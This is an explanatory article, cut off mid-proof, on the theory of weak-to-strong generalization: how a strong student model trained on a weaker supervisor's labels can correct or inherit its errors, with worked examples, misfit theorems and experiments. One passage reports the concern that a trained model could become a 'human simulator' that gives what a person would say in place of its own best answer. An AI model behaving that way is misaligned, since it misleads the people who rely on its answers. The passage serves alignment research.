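# Whether a stronger model can learn its supervisor's mistakes, and how that limits weak-to-strong generalization

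## How a student can outperform its supervisor, and why the kind of error matters

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable machine learning model learns from the labels of a less capable source and ends up more accurate than that source. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "positive" for a film review. The less capable source is the weak supervisor, which may be a small model, a hand-written rule or a person, and its labels are weak labels. The more capable model is the student. AI safety researchers study weak-to-strong generalization because people may one day be the weak supervisors, training systems whose work they cannot reliably check.

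Training pushes the student to reproduce the weak labels, including their mistakes. A student that reproduced every mistake would be exactly as good as its supervisor. A student can do better only if it doesn't learn some of the mistakes it sees in training, so a theory of the gain has to explain which mistakes a student learns.

### The setup

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) proposed a way to study this using models as both supervisor and student. The researchers took a small language model, pretrained on a large body of general text, and trained it further on correct labels for one task. This small model, the weak supervisor, then labelled a fresh set of examples, and the researchers trained a much larger pretrained model on those weak labels, without access to the correct ones. They also trained the same large model on correct labels and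 used its accuracy as the ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do on the task.

They ran the procedure with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data behind ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every setting, though the margins varied widely. The small model stands in for a human supervisor here. Because the experimenters have the correct answers, they can score both the student and the supervisor, which nobody could do with a real superhuman student.

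Researchers still use this setup. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which copies of the model Claude searched for better ways to train a student on weak labels. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, according to the full account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across tasks, since five points may be a lot on one task and very little on another. Burns and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

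PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means that the student performs only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it performs as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. Small changes in student accuracy affect PGR more when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. One more point of accuracy raises PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 if the gap is 2 points.

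### A worked example

Take a yes-or-no task with 1,000 test inputs, where the supervisor gets 700 right and 300 wrong, and the ceiling is 90%. Suppose the student copies 60% of the supervisor's errors and disagrees with 5% of its correct labels.

The student repeats 180 of the 300 errors. On the other 120, it gives the opposite answer, which is correct because there are only two possible answers. It matches 665 of the 700 correct labels and gets the other 35 wrong. The student is therefore right on 665 + 120 = 785 inputs, an accuracy of 78.5%. Its agreement with the supervisor, the share of inputs on which both give the same answer, is (665 + 180) / 1,000, or 84.5%. The PGR is (78.5 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.425.

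In general, if the supervisor's accuracy is *a*, and the student copies a share *c* of the errors and departs from a share *d* of the correct labels, then

gain = (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) − *a* × *d*

The first term counts the corrections and the second counts the new mistakes. In the example, they are 12 and 3.5 points, for a net gain of 8.5 points. The next table keeps the supervisor at 70% and the ceiling at 90%, and mainly varies how many errors the student copies.

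| Errors copied | Correct labels departed from | Student accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 5% | 69.5% | 93.5% | −0.025 |
| 60% | 5% | 78.5% | 84.5% | 0.425 |
| 30% | 5% | 87.5% | 75.5% | 0.875 |

A student that copies all of its supervisor's labels, including the errors, has a PGR of exactly 0, whatever the ceiling. A student that departs from 5% of the correct labels must correct about 12% of the errors to break even, because the supervisor's correct labels outnumber its errors.

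Agreement gives only limited information about how many errors a student copied. A student that copied no errors could agree with this supervisor on at most 700 inputs, so agreement on 845 means the student copied at least 145 errors (the true number is 180). But a second student could also agree on 845 inputs by copying all 300 errors and only 545 of the correct labels, which would make it 54.5% accurate. To tell the two students apart, one has to measure agreement separately on the inputs the supervisor got right and the ones it got wrong, as Burns and colleagues do, and that requires the correct answers.

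The arithmetic doesn't explain why a student would correct 120 errors when its training pushed it to repeat them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that starts at 60% accuracy, trains on labels from a 70% supervisor and finishes at 75%. This can happen because the student may already be good on inputs where the supervisor is poor, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show. Burns and colleagues similarly suggest that a strong pretrained model probably already has a decent internal representation of the task, and the weak labels only have to get it to draw on that representation. Whether the student learns to do the task or to copy the supervisor's habits depends on what the wrong labels look like.

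### Random slips and systematic errors

The first case is a supervisor whose mistakes are all random slips. It knows the right answer to every input but writes down the wrong one with probability η, below one half, independently each time. This is called random classification noise, and it is the oldest and most benign model in the theory of learning from bad labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short calculation that shows why it is benign.

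Let *R* be a classifier's true error rate. The classifier can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is intact, which happens with probability (1 − η)*R*, or the classifier is right and the label has flipped, with probability η(1 − *R*). The sum is

disagreement with the noisy labels = η + (1 − 2η)*R*

At η = 0.3 this is 0.3 + 0.4*R*. A perfect classifier disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a classifier with 10% true error disagrees with 34%. Disagreement rises with true error, so the classifier that fits the noisy labels best also has the lowest true error. That holds even if the student's class of functions (all the input-output rules it could end up with) does not contain the true function. Noisier labels do require more data. In the basic bound that Diochnos proves, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², which is a factor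 of 6.25 at a noise rate of 30%.

A supervisor of this kind can train a student well even if it is only 70% accurate. Suppose the best function in the student's class is 90% accurate. With enough weak labels and a training method that finds the best fit, the student's accuracy approaches 90% and the PGR approaches 1. At 90% accuracy, the student would agree with the supervisor on only 66% of examples.

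Another 70% supervisor might be wrong on every input with some recognizable feature, such as every answer above a certain length, and right on the rest. The perfect classifier again disagrees with 30% of the labels, but a classifier that has learned the supervisor's rule, including its errors on long answers, disagrees with none. The best fit to the labels is now a copy of the supervisor, and more data favors that copy more strongly. Burns and colleagues likewise conclude that, with unlimited training data, the plain version of their method should result in perfect imitation of the weak labels and a PGR of zero.

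An error is systematic when it follows from features of the input and so recurs on similar inputs. A trained model's errors are mostly systematic. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) gives the example of a model that labels medical images. If two radiographs share the same ambiguous shadow, a frozen model (one whose parameters no longer change) will err in the same way on both. Such errors don't cancel out as examples accumulate, the way independent errors do. Hand-written rules show this even more clearly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a rule that marks any text with the word "incredible" as positive and any text with "horrible" as negative. The rule will therefore mislabel a review that calls a film "an incredible waste of two hours" every time it is applied.

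Lang and colleagues conclude that the standard noise models do not fit this kind of supervision. Those models assume that an outside process corrupts correct labels with some probability. Under class-conditional noise, that probability depends only on the true class. Under Massart noise, it can vary between inputs, to allow for hard cases, but must stay below one half for every input. A supervisor that always gives the same answer to the same input has an error rate of either 0 or 1 on each input, so every input it gets wrong violates the Massart condition. Burns and colleagues call the errors in their weak labels "instance-dependent", the usual term for noise that varies with the input, but Lang and colleagues doubt that even this term fits when the errors aren't random.

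The noise models can still apply if we average over regions of similar inputs instead of looking at single points, provided the supervisor is right on most of each region. Diochnos notes that labels produced by an earlier model may be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the input space, and there most of the neighbours' labels are also wrong.

Slips and systematic errors are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because most real supervisors probably make both. A language model that samples its answers at random can label the same input differently on two tries, and a human rater gets tired. Errors that are a fixed function of the input can also be hard to copy. Suppose a supervisor's errors followed a scrambling formula unrelated to the inputs' meaning. The errors would be repeatable, but a student that had not worked out the formula could not predict them on new inputs,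 so for that student they would behave much like random errors.

### What "learnable" can mean

So the supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine how much the student gains. A common thesis in this literature is that, at equal supervisor accuracy, the gain depends on whether the errors are learnable, meaning that the student can reproduce them on new inputs. Burns and colleagues suggest, based partly on initial experiments that varied the errors, that the result depends heavily on how the supervisor's errors are structured and how easy they are to imitate. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) make a related point about choosing among supervisors: supervisors with equal average error can have students with quite different errors.

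Whether an error is learnable in this sense depends on both the error and the student. A student that only counts words can learn Lang and colleagues' word rule exactly, by letting "incredible" push its answer strongly towards positive and "horrible" push it just as strongly towards negative, while ignoring all other words. It then reproduces every weak label, including the wrong ones. A student that works from a representation of the whole sentence may have trouble reproducing the rule, because its representation of "an incredible waste" is close to those of other complaints.

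Theorists have defined learnable errors in three ways. An error may count as learnable when the student's class of functions contains it. Li and Cai summarize the mechanism this way: the student inherits the components of the error that it can represent. This is close to the finding of *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that the gain scales with misfit, the disagreement that remains between student and supervisor after training. Lang and colleagues call an error learnable if the student can fit it without making other mistakes, for instance on similar inputs that the supervisor labelled correctly. Others call an error learnable when training picks it up early or from little data.

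The last reading addresses an objection to the other two. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) argues that theories based on misfit, or on the student's inability to fit mistakes, are often abstract and typically guarantee nothing about practical training by gradient steps, the small repeated adjustments by which neural networks learn. The readings can also give different answers for the same case. A very large network may be able to represent the scrambled errors described above, so they count as learnable under the containment test, but it may still need far more examples than anyone has to reproduce them on new inputs.

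Researchers disagree about whether a strong student would learn to reproduce human errors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a student trained under human supervision might become a "human simulator", a model that outputs what a person would say instead of its own best answer. The opposing view is that a strong pretrained student also represents the correct answer well, and that human errors may be as hard for it to fit as a small model's errors.

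## The student inherits only the errors it can represent

A student cannot copy an error that lies outside the set of functions it can compute. For example, if a student can only fit straight lines and its supervisor's answers follow a line plus a wobble, training on those answers produces a line without the wobble. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur show that, under certain conditions, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the error that remains between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels after training. They assume nothing about how the supervisor goes wrong, so the result covers both random and systematic errors.

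### The misfit theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns regression, where each answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the correct number. In each model, a pretrained network turns the input into a list of features, called a representation, and a simple function, called the head, turns those features into an answer. Training adjusts only the head and leaves the representation fixed.

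Call the target *f*, the supervisor's function *g*, and the student's function after training *s*. Let *V* be the set of all functions the student can reach by changing its head. Write ‖*h*‖² for the average of *h*(*x*)² over inputs, and ⟨*h*, *k*⟩ for the average of *h*(*x*)*k*(*x*). The theorem has three conditions. Training must find the function in *V* that is closest to *g*. The set *V* must be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, as it does for linear heads. And *V* must contain *f*, so that the target is realizable. Then

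‖*s* − *f*‖² ≤ ‖*g* − *f*‖² − ‖*s* − *g*‖²

or in words, student error is at most weak error minus misfit.

The proof starts by inserting *s* between *g* and *f* and expanding the square:

‖*g* − *f*‖² = ‖*g* − *s*‖² + ‖*s* − *f*‖² + 2⟨*g* − *s*, *s* − *f*⟩

The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. To check that, take a small step from the student towards the target, to the function *s* + *t*(*f* − *s*), where *t* is a small positive fraction. This function is a weighted average of *s* and *f*. Both belong to *V*, so by convexity the new function does too. But *s* is the closest function to *g* in the whole of *V*, so the new function cannot be closer:

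‖*g* − *s* − *t*(*f* − *s*)‖² ≥ ‖*g* − *s*‖²

Expanding the left side, cancelling ‖*g* − *s*‖² and dividing by *t* leaves

2⟨*g* − *s*, *s* − *f*⟩ + *t*‖*s* − *f*‖² ≥ 0

As *t* shrinks to zero the second term vanishes, so ⟨*g* − *s*, *s* − *f*⟩ cannot be negative, which completes the proof.

Geometrically, the student is the projection of the supervisor onto *V*. In the triangle with corners *g*, *s* and *f*, the angle at *s* is at least a right angle, and the theorem is the Pythagorean inequality for that triangle. It follows that moving away from the supervisor always helps on balance. Charikar and colleagues remark that any misfit under these conditions is "in the correct direction", in contrast to classification, where the kind of disagreement can matter as well as the amount.

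Real students meet the conditions only roughly, so a second theorem relaxes two of them. Let ε be the error of the best function in *V*, which is zero in the realizable case, and let the student train on *n* weakly labelled examples instead of on every possible input. If all the functions have outputs within a fixed range, then with probability at least 1 − δ

student error ≤ weak error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((*C*/*n*)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/*n*)^¼)

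Here *C* measures the complexity of the student's class and O(·) hides constant factors. The √ε comes from the triangle inequality, which holds for distances but not for squared distances. Squaring the inequality to recover errors leaves cross terms of about √ε. The fourth roots arise similarly. With *n* examples, the fit on the sample differs from the true fit by something like 1/√*n*, and converting that difference into a distance between the fitted student and the ideal one requires another square root.

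These extra terms shrink slowly. An ε of 0.01 adds a term proportional to 0.1, and halving a sampling term takes 16 times as many examples. If the extra terms add up to more than the misfit, the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

### Errors inside and outside the student's space

If *V* is a linear subspace, as it is for an unconstrained linear head, we can step from *s* away from the target as well as towards it without leaving *V*. Applying the same argument in both directions shows that the cross term is exactly zero, so the gain equals the misfit in the realizable case.

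A subspace also makes it possible to follow the error itself. Write the supervisor as *g* = *f* + *e*, where *e* is its error. Any function *h* splits into a part *Ph* inside *V* and a part *Qh* that is uncorrelated with everything in *V*. Training on the weak labels gives the student *Pg* = *Pf* + *Pe*. Subtracting the target leaves *Pe* − *Qf*, and since these two parts are uncorrelated,

student error = ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qf*‖²

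weak error = ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qe*‖²

gain = ‖*Qe*‖² − ‖*Qf*‖²

Li and Cai prove this identity and note that it reduces to the misfit result when the student can represent the target. The student inherits all of *Pe* and none of *Qe*, but its error also includes the part of the target that it cannot represent.

Suppose two features, *u* and *v*, are uncorrelated and each have an average square of 1, and the student can use only *u*. The target is 2*u*. A supervisor that answers 2.6*u* + 0.8*v* has an error of 0.6*u* inside the student's space and 0.8*v* outside it, so its weak error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00. The student's best fit to the supervisor is 2.6*u*, which leaves an error of 0.36. The other rows of the table keep the weak error at 1.00 but divide it differently between the two features.

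| Supervisor's answer | Error inside | Error outside | Weak error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6*u* + 0.8*v* | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 2.8*u* + 0.6*v* | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 3*u* | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

All three supervisors are equally accurate. Li and Cai show more generally that, for a given weak error, the student's error can range from ‖*Qf*‖² to ‖*Qf*‖² plus the whole weak error, depending only on the direction of the supervisor's error.

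If the target in the example were 2*u* + 0.5*v*, the student could no longer represent it. With the supervisor's error still at 0.6*u* + 0.8*v*, the gain would fall to 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. The misfit would rise to 1.3² = 1.69, because the student would fail to fit both the correct 0.5*v* and the mistaken 0.8*v*. If the *v* part of the error were −0.8*v* instead, the gain would still be 0.39 but the misfit would be only 0.09. So when the student can't represent the target, the misfit can be far above or far below the gain, and correct answers are needed to tell which.

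### Why a larger student can gain less

If the student in the table could also use *v*, it could represent all three supervisors exactly. The best fit to the weak labels would then be the supervisor itself, and the gain would be zero in every row. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) also acknowledge, in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, that if the supervisor belongs to the student's class, the student becomes a copy of it and the misfit is 0.

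Enlarging *V* shrinks ‖*Qf*‖², which helps, and shrinks ‖*Qe*‖², which hurts. Once *V* contains the target, enlarging it further can only add more of the supervisor's errors. The best student's class would therefore contain the target and as little else as possible. This is awkward for the account, because people usually call a model strong for being able to compute more functions than a weaker one.

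Charikar and colleagues argue that a model's strength should mean the quality of its representation, not its expressive power. In their synthetic experiments, a random five-layer network turns 8 inputs into 16 features, and each task is a linear function of those features. They pretrained a 2-layer network and an 8-layer network on ten such tasks, with 2,000 examples per task, to get a weak and a strong representation. Both representations have 16 features, and both models fit linear heads on top. The heads are therefore equally flexible, and the models differ only in which functions their features can express.

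The researchers then drew 100 new tasks. For each one, they fitted the weak model's head to 2,000 correct labels, used it to label 2,000 fresh inputs, and fitted the strong model's head to those labels. Across the tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They got the same result when they gave the student the true features, and when they made both representations by adding noise to the true network's weights (with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the student and 0.05 for the supervisor). The result with the true features was all but guaranteed, because the equality follows algebraically for a linear head and a realizable target, apart from sampling error and imperfect optimization. The other two results are more informative, because they suggest that the part of the target the student couldn't represent was small compared with the supervisor's errors.

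The researchers also reversed the roles, so that the 8-layer network supervised the 2-layer one. The student did worse than its supervisor by about the amount of the misfit. The split above explains why, since a supervisor with almost no error gives a misfit of ‖*Qf*‖² and a gain of −‖*Qf*‖², so the plot of gain against misfit slopes down instead of up.

Charikar and colleagues then restored the original roles but cut the pretraining data to five tasks with 250 examples each. The plot again resembled the one from the reversed roles, with the 8-layer student losing accuracy. They infer that the simpler 2-layer network learned the better representation from so little data, which would make it, judged by its representation, the stronger model.

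This answer removes the contradiction but narrows the claim. On this view, a good representation lets the student express the target but not the supervisor's errors, and size alone does not provide one. The errors in these experiments came from a small network's poor features, which a better-trained network is unlikely to share. The experiments don't test errors that good features could easily express.

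### Evidence from molecules and text

Charikar and colleagues ran tests on real data using three datasets of molecular properties: ESOL (solubility in water), FreeSolv (the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves) and Lipop (how readily a molecule dissolves in fats). The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The supervisors were 2-layer networks of various widths, pretrained for two epochs. The student and supervisors all used linear heads. The gain again tracked the misfit, as it did in text tasks that involved scoring school essays and French reviews of public services.

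The theory suggests a rule for choosing among supervisors. Weak error minus misfit is an upper bound on the student's error, up to the extra terms, so one can train a student on each supervisor's labels and keep the student with the lowest bound. (The rule needs some correct labels, to measure the weak error.) On Lipop it worked:

| Width of supervisor | Weak error minus misfit | Student's true error |
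|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

The student with the lowest bound also had the lowest true error, and the bound ranks the other students roughly correctly. But the true error exceeds the bound in every row, by 0.04 to 0.17. The first theorem's inequality therefore fails on this dataset, and only the second theorem, which has extra terms, is consistent with the results.

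The discrepancies are larger on the other two datasets. On ESOL, four of the eight bounds were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, although the rule still picked the best student, which had a bound of −0.888 and a true error of 1.391. On FreeSolv, it picked a student with a true error of 4.997, although three others did better, the best with an error of 3.840. So the misfit is useful for ranking supervisors in these experiments, but it does not reliably predict the student's accuracy.

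### From squared error to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, where a model outputs probabilities and training minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes low probability on the label. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem to this case by replacing squared distance with a Bregman divergence. Take a bowl-shaped function ψ and define

*D*(*x*, *y*) = ψ(*x*) − ψ(*y*) − ∇ψ(*y*) · (*x* − *y*)

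This is the height of ψ at *x* above the flat surface that touches ψ at *y*. With ψ(*x*) = ‖*x*‖² it is the squared distance. With ψ(*x*) = Σ *x*ᵢ log *x*ᵢ it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't depend on the model. A version of the Pythagorean inequality holds for every Bregman divergence, so the projection proof carries over. For a convex class that contains the target, and a student that minimizes the divergence,

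student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − KL(student ‖ supervisor)

Unlike squared distance, a Bregman divergence can change when its arguments are swapped. The theorem requires training that minimizes KL(student ‖ supervisor), but ordinary training on weak labels minimizes KL(supervisor ‖ student), so the guarantee applies to a somewhat unusual training method. The guarantee also covers the loss rather than accuracy, and a lower loss usually but not always means higher accuracy.

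Convexity is harder to satisfy. A standard classifier passes the output of a linear head through a squashing function to get a probability, and the average of two such classifiers is generally not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted mixture of *k* heads on the student's features. The inequality then holds with an extra error of order 1/√*k*, or √(*c*/*k*) with *c* classes. With 100 heads, √(*c*/*k*) is about 0.14 for two classes but more than 3 for the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet image dataset.

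In synthetic tasks with 100 heads, the gain and the misfit were nearly equal, though the match was noisier with 100 classes. The researchers also used GPT-2, a small language model, to supervise its three larger versions on four text datasets. Larger students had larger misfits and lower test losses. This supports the view that strength is a matter of representation, since the larger models gave the head more features to work with yet fitted the weak labels less closely.

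But on the real datasets, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attributed much of the discrepancy to realizability, because even students trained on correct labels had a substantial loss. When they scored the models against the predictions of the best such student instead of the true labels, the gain and the misfit came much closer together. That check supports their explanation, although it changes the target to one the student can represent.

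A weaker result holds for the ordinary order of training, and it needs neither convexity nor realizability. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's loss and the supervisor's loss, both measured as KL divergence from the truth, differ by at most a constant times √misfit. A student with a small misfit therefore can't be much better or much worse than its supervisor. A large misfit allows a gain but doesn't guarantee one.

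### Errors that come from the supervisor's own features

The theorems so far barely address where the supervisor's errors come from. Two other analyses derive these errors from the supervisor's features. If those features cannot represent part of the answer, the student inherits the resulting error to the extent that its own features can represent it. If the supervisor's training labels were noisy, the student inherits the resulting error in the directions that both models use.

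*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) separates each model's representation into principal directions, which can be estimated well from a sample of data, and the rest. Only what a model learns through its principal directions affects its answers on new inputs. Let *P*w and *P*s be (regularized) projections onto the output patterns that the supervisor and the student can express through those directions, and let *y* be the correct answers. The supervisor misses (*I* − *P*w)*y*, the part of the answers it cannot express. The student inherits *P*s(*I* − *P*w)*y*, the part of that error it can express. The mean square of this inherited error is, up to a vanishing term, the gap between the student and the same model trained on correct labels.

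In their toy example, the correct answer *y* is random with variance 1. The supervisor's useful feature is a noisy version of *y*, in which *y* accounts for 60% of the variance and independent noise *z* for the rest. The best prediction from this feature is 0.6*y* + 0.49*z*. The supervisor's error therefore has two parts: 0.4*y*, because the prediction is scaled down to limit the effect of the noise, and 0.49*z*, from the noise that remains. Its mean squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has *y* itself as a feature, along with many small noise features. It inherits the 0.4*y* error, because it can express a multiple of *y*, but not the 0.49*z* error, so its mean squared error on new inputs is 0.16.

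The student in this example fits the weak labels almost perfectly on its training data, because its many noise features let it memorize the part of the labels that *y* cannot explain. The memorized part has almost no effect on new inputs. The misfit would be close to zero on the training examples, which would wrongly suggest no gain. It has to be measured on new inputs, because a student can fit an error in training without reproducing it elsewhere.

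Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study errors that the supervisor makes because its own training labels were noisy. Suppose the supervisor's features span *d*w dimensions and the student's span *d*s, with an overlap of *d*o. The supervisor trains on *n* noisy labels and the student on *N* weak labels. The supervisor's error from noise is proportional to *d*w/*n*, and the student's to

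*d*o/*n* + (*d*s/*N*) × (*d*w − *d*o)/*n*

The first term is the error in the shared dimensions, which the student inherits in full. The second is the error in dimensions that only the supervisor uses. This error acts as random noise for the student and averages out as the number of weak labels grows. With *d*w = 100, *d*s = 50, *n* = 1,000 and *N* = 5,000, the supervisor's error is 0.100. The student's error is about 0.021 if the overlap is 20 dimensions, and about 0.051 if the supervisor's features include all 50 of the student's.

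Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two ways of recognizing a car's brand. A supervisor that relies on the shape of the body makes mistakes that are almost unrelated to the logo, so a student that reads the logo can treat them as noise. Their analysis assumes that both models can represent the task well, so label noise is the main source of error. It does not cover a supervisor that learns the same wrong version of the task every time it is trained.

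### What fails when the whole network trains

In practice, researchers often adjust all of a student's weights, not just a head. The functions a deep network can reach this way do not generally form a convex set. The proof then fails at the step from the student towards the target, because the functions along that path may not belong to the class.

A student can end up with a larger error than its supervisor even when it can represent the target. For example, if functions are points on a line, with the target at 0 and the supervisor at 1, and the student can only be at 0 or 1.8, training puts it at 1.8 because that is closer to the supervisor. The student's error is then 1.8² = 3.24, compared with the supervisor's error of 1, even though the misfit between them is 0.64. If the student could also represent every point between 0 and 1.8, it would settle on 1 and match its supervisor exactly.

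Such failures are possible but may be uncommon. Charikar and colleagues repeated their synthetic test with three kinds of non-convex head, made by adding a standard nonlinear function after the linear one, and the gain still tracked the misfit. These heads depart only mildly from convexity compared with training a whole network.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop convexity and realizability altogether. They treat the supervisor and the student as random outcomes of training, which vary with the data sample and the starting point. Many different supervisors could have led to the same finished student. The average prediction of those supervisors, weighted by how probable each is, is what they call the posterior mean teacher. For squared error, and averaging over training runs, they prove

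student error ≤ weak error − misfit + 2 × √(student error) × √(distance)

where the distance is the average squared difference between the student and its posterior mean teacher. If the student coincides with that average, the last term vanishes and the gain equals the misfit. The misfit is then the spread of the possible supervisors around their average. A student of this ideal kind drops whatever varies from one supervisor to another and keeps whatever they have in common, including any mistake that all of them make.

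Xu and colleagues prove that a student reaches the ideal only for a special case, in which the supervisor is linear and has more weights than the student has weak labels. As the student grows much larger than the supervisor, the last term goes to zero and the gain approaches *B*(1 − *n*/*d*w), where *n* is the number of weak labels, *d*w the number of supervisor weights and *B* the variance of those weights. With half as many labels as weights, the gain is *B*/2. Even a very large student gains, because there are too few labels to determine the supervisor fully. The setting is rather artificial, though, because its assumptions make the average supervisor's output shrink to zero as the dimension grows, so nearly everything the student could inherit is random variation.

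The experiments used full fine-tuning on GPT-2 models and on Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, students trained on the averaged labels of several supervisors had a lower test loss than students with one supervisor, as the theory predicts. But most of the loss was bias, the error that remains after averaging predictions over training runs, and larger students improved mainly by reducing it. The ideal case can't explain that improvement, because a student that matches its posterior mean teacher has the same bias as its supervisor.

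The same experiments included a reversed loss much like the one in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem. On a dataset of helpfulness preferences, it outperformed ordinary cross-entropy in all six pairings of supervisor and student, by up to 1.4 percentage points. On a harmlessness dataset, it did worse in five of the six, by up to 1.1 points. The task evidently matters more than whether the loss is reversed.

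Full fine-tuning may also be closer to the linear case than it looks. Xue and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both cite work finding that fine-tuning a large pretrained network behaves approximately like fitting a linear model. Its features are the gradients of the network's output, one for each weight, so the student's space is linear again and the split into *Pe* and *Qe* applies. But a network with billions of weights then has billions of features, usually far more than it has training examples, and it can fit almost any set of weak labels exactly. The limits of the class then no longer stop the student from fitting an error in training. The student is still protected, as in the toy example, because some of the errors it fits do not carry over to new inputs. Xue and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned all of Qwen-7B on labels from 28 smaller models. The student's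 error rose with a measure of how much of what the supervisor could not express lay within the student's principal directions.

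## The student corrects errors that clash with their neighbours

Training may discourage a network from copying its supervisor's errors even if the network can represent all of them. Suppose the supervisor has marked a negative film review as positive, while nine paraphrases of that review carry the correct label. A student that gives all ten reviews the same answer matches nine labels if it calls them negative and only one if it calls them positive. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favors calling them all negative, which corrects the supervisor's error. To match all ten labels, the student would have to give different answers to reviews that mean the same thing.

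Lang and colleagues base a theory on this conflict. Their theory depends on which inputs lie close to each other, whereas the misfit theorem of *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* depends on which errors the student can represent.

### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The theory concerns classification and allows the supervisor to leave some inputs unlabelled. For instance, Lang and colleagues' rule for film reviews labels a review only if one of the words "incredible" and "horrible" occurs more often than the other. Inputs with a weak label are called covered, and the rest are called uncovered. The student trains only on covered inputs but has to classify every input.

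Lang and colleagues want to explain two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student corrects enough of the supervisor's errors to be more accurate than the weak labels on the covered inputs, which are the ones the supervisor labelled. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on inputs the supervisor did not label.

The theorems apply separately to each true class, such as all the reviews that really are negative. Within a class, the supervisor's error rate α is the share of covered inputs it labels wrongly, and α must be below one half.

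Every input has a set of neighbours, which might be all inputs within some distance of it in a model's representation, or all its fluent paraphrases. The theorems hold for any definition in which neighbours are mutual. A student is robust at an input if it gives that input and all its neighbours the same answer. This is adversarial robustness, since an adversary could not change the answer by swapping the input for one of its neighbours.

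Expansion measures how far one set of inputs reaches into another. Take two sets *A* and *B*, and let *N*(*U*) be all the neighbours of a subset *U* of *B*. The pair satisfies (*c*, *q*)-expansion if

P(*N*(*U*) | *A*) > *c* × P(*U* | *B*) for every *U* with P(*U* | *B*) > *q*

With *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, for example, any subset that makes up half of *B* must have neighbours that make up more than 40% of *A*. Subsets smaller than a tenth of *B* are exempt, because otherwise a few isolated inputs would make the whole set fail the condition.

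Requiring every subset to expand would be too strict. For pseudolabel correction, *A* is the set of wrongly labelled inputs and *B* is the set of correctly labelled ones. The only subsets that have to expand are those on which some function in the student's class is both correct and robust. The constant *c* therefore depends on the student as well as the data.

### Why expansion forces corrections

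Lang and colleagues' first theorem bounds the student's true error on the covered inputs of one class. Write *m* for the misfit, here the share of those inputs on which the student disagrees with the weak label, and ρ for the share on which it is not robust. Then

student error ≤ *m* + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + (2α / (1 − 2α)) × ρ

The correctly labelled inputs must expand to the wrongly labelled ones with *q* below ¾(1 − 2α). The share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the label or is not robust must also be at most (1 − α + 3*c*α)/4.

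The triangle inequality alone gives a bound of *m* + α, since a student that differs from the labels on a share *m* of inputs can't be wrong on more than *m* + α of them. Expansion improves on this by shrinking the α term, which becomes negative once *c* exceeds two thirds. The last term raises the bound to account for inconsistency between neighbours.

The proof is short if the student is robust everywhere. Let *d* be the share of correct labels that the student departs from and *k* the share of wrong labels that it corrects. Assume two classes for simplicity. The same count as in the earlier example with 1,000 test inputs then gives

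*m* = (1 − α)*d* + α*k*

student error = (1 − α)*d* + α(1 − *k*) = *m* + α(1 − 2*k*)

To bound the error, we need a lower limit on *k*. The student is right on a share 1 − *d* of the correctly labelled inputs. By expansion, the neighbours of those inputs make up at least *c*(1 − *d*) of the wrongly labelled ones. A robust student gives these neighbours the same answer, and since they belong to the same true class, the answer is right. So *k* ≥ *c*(1 − *d*), and

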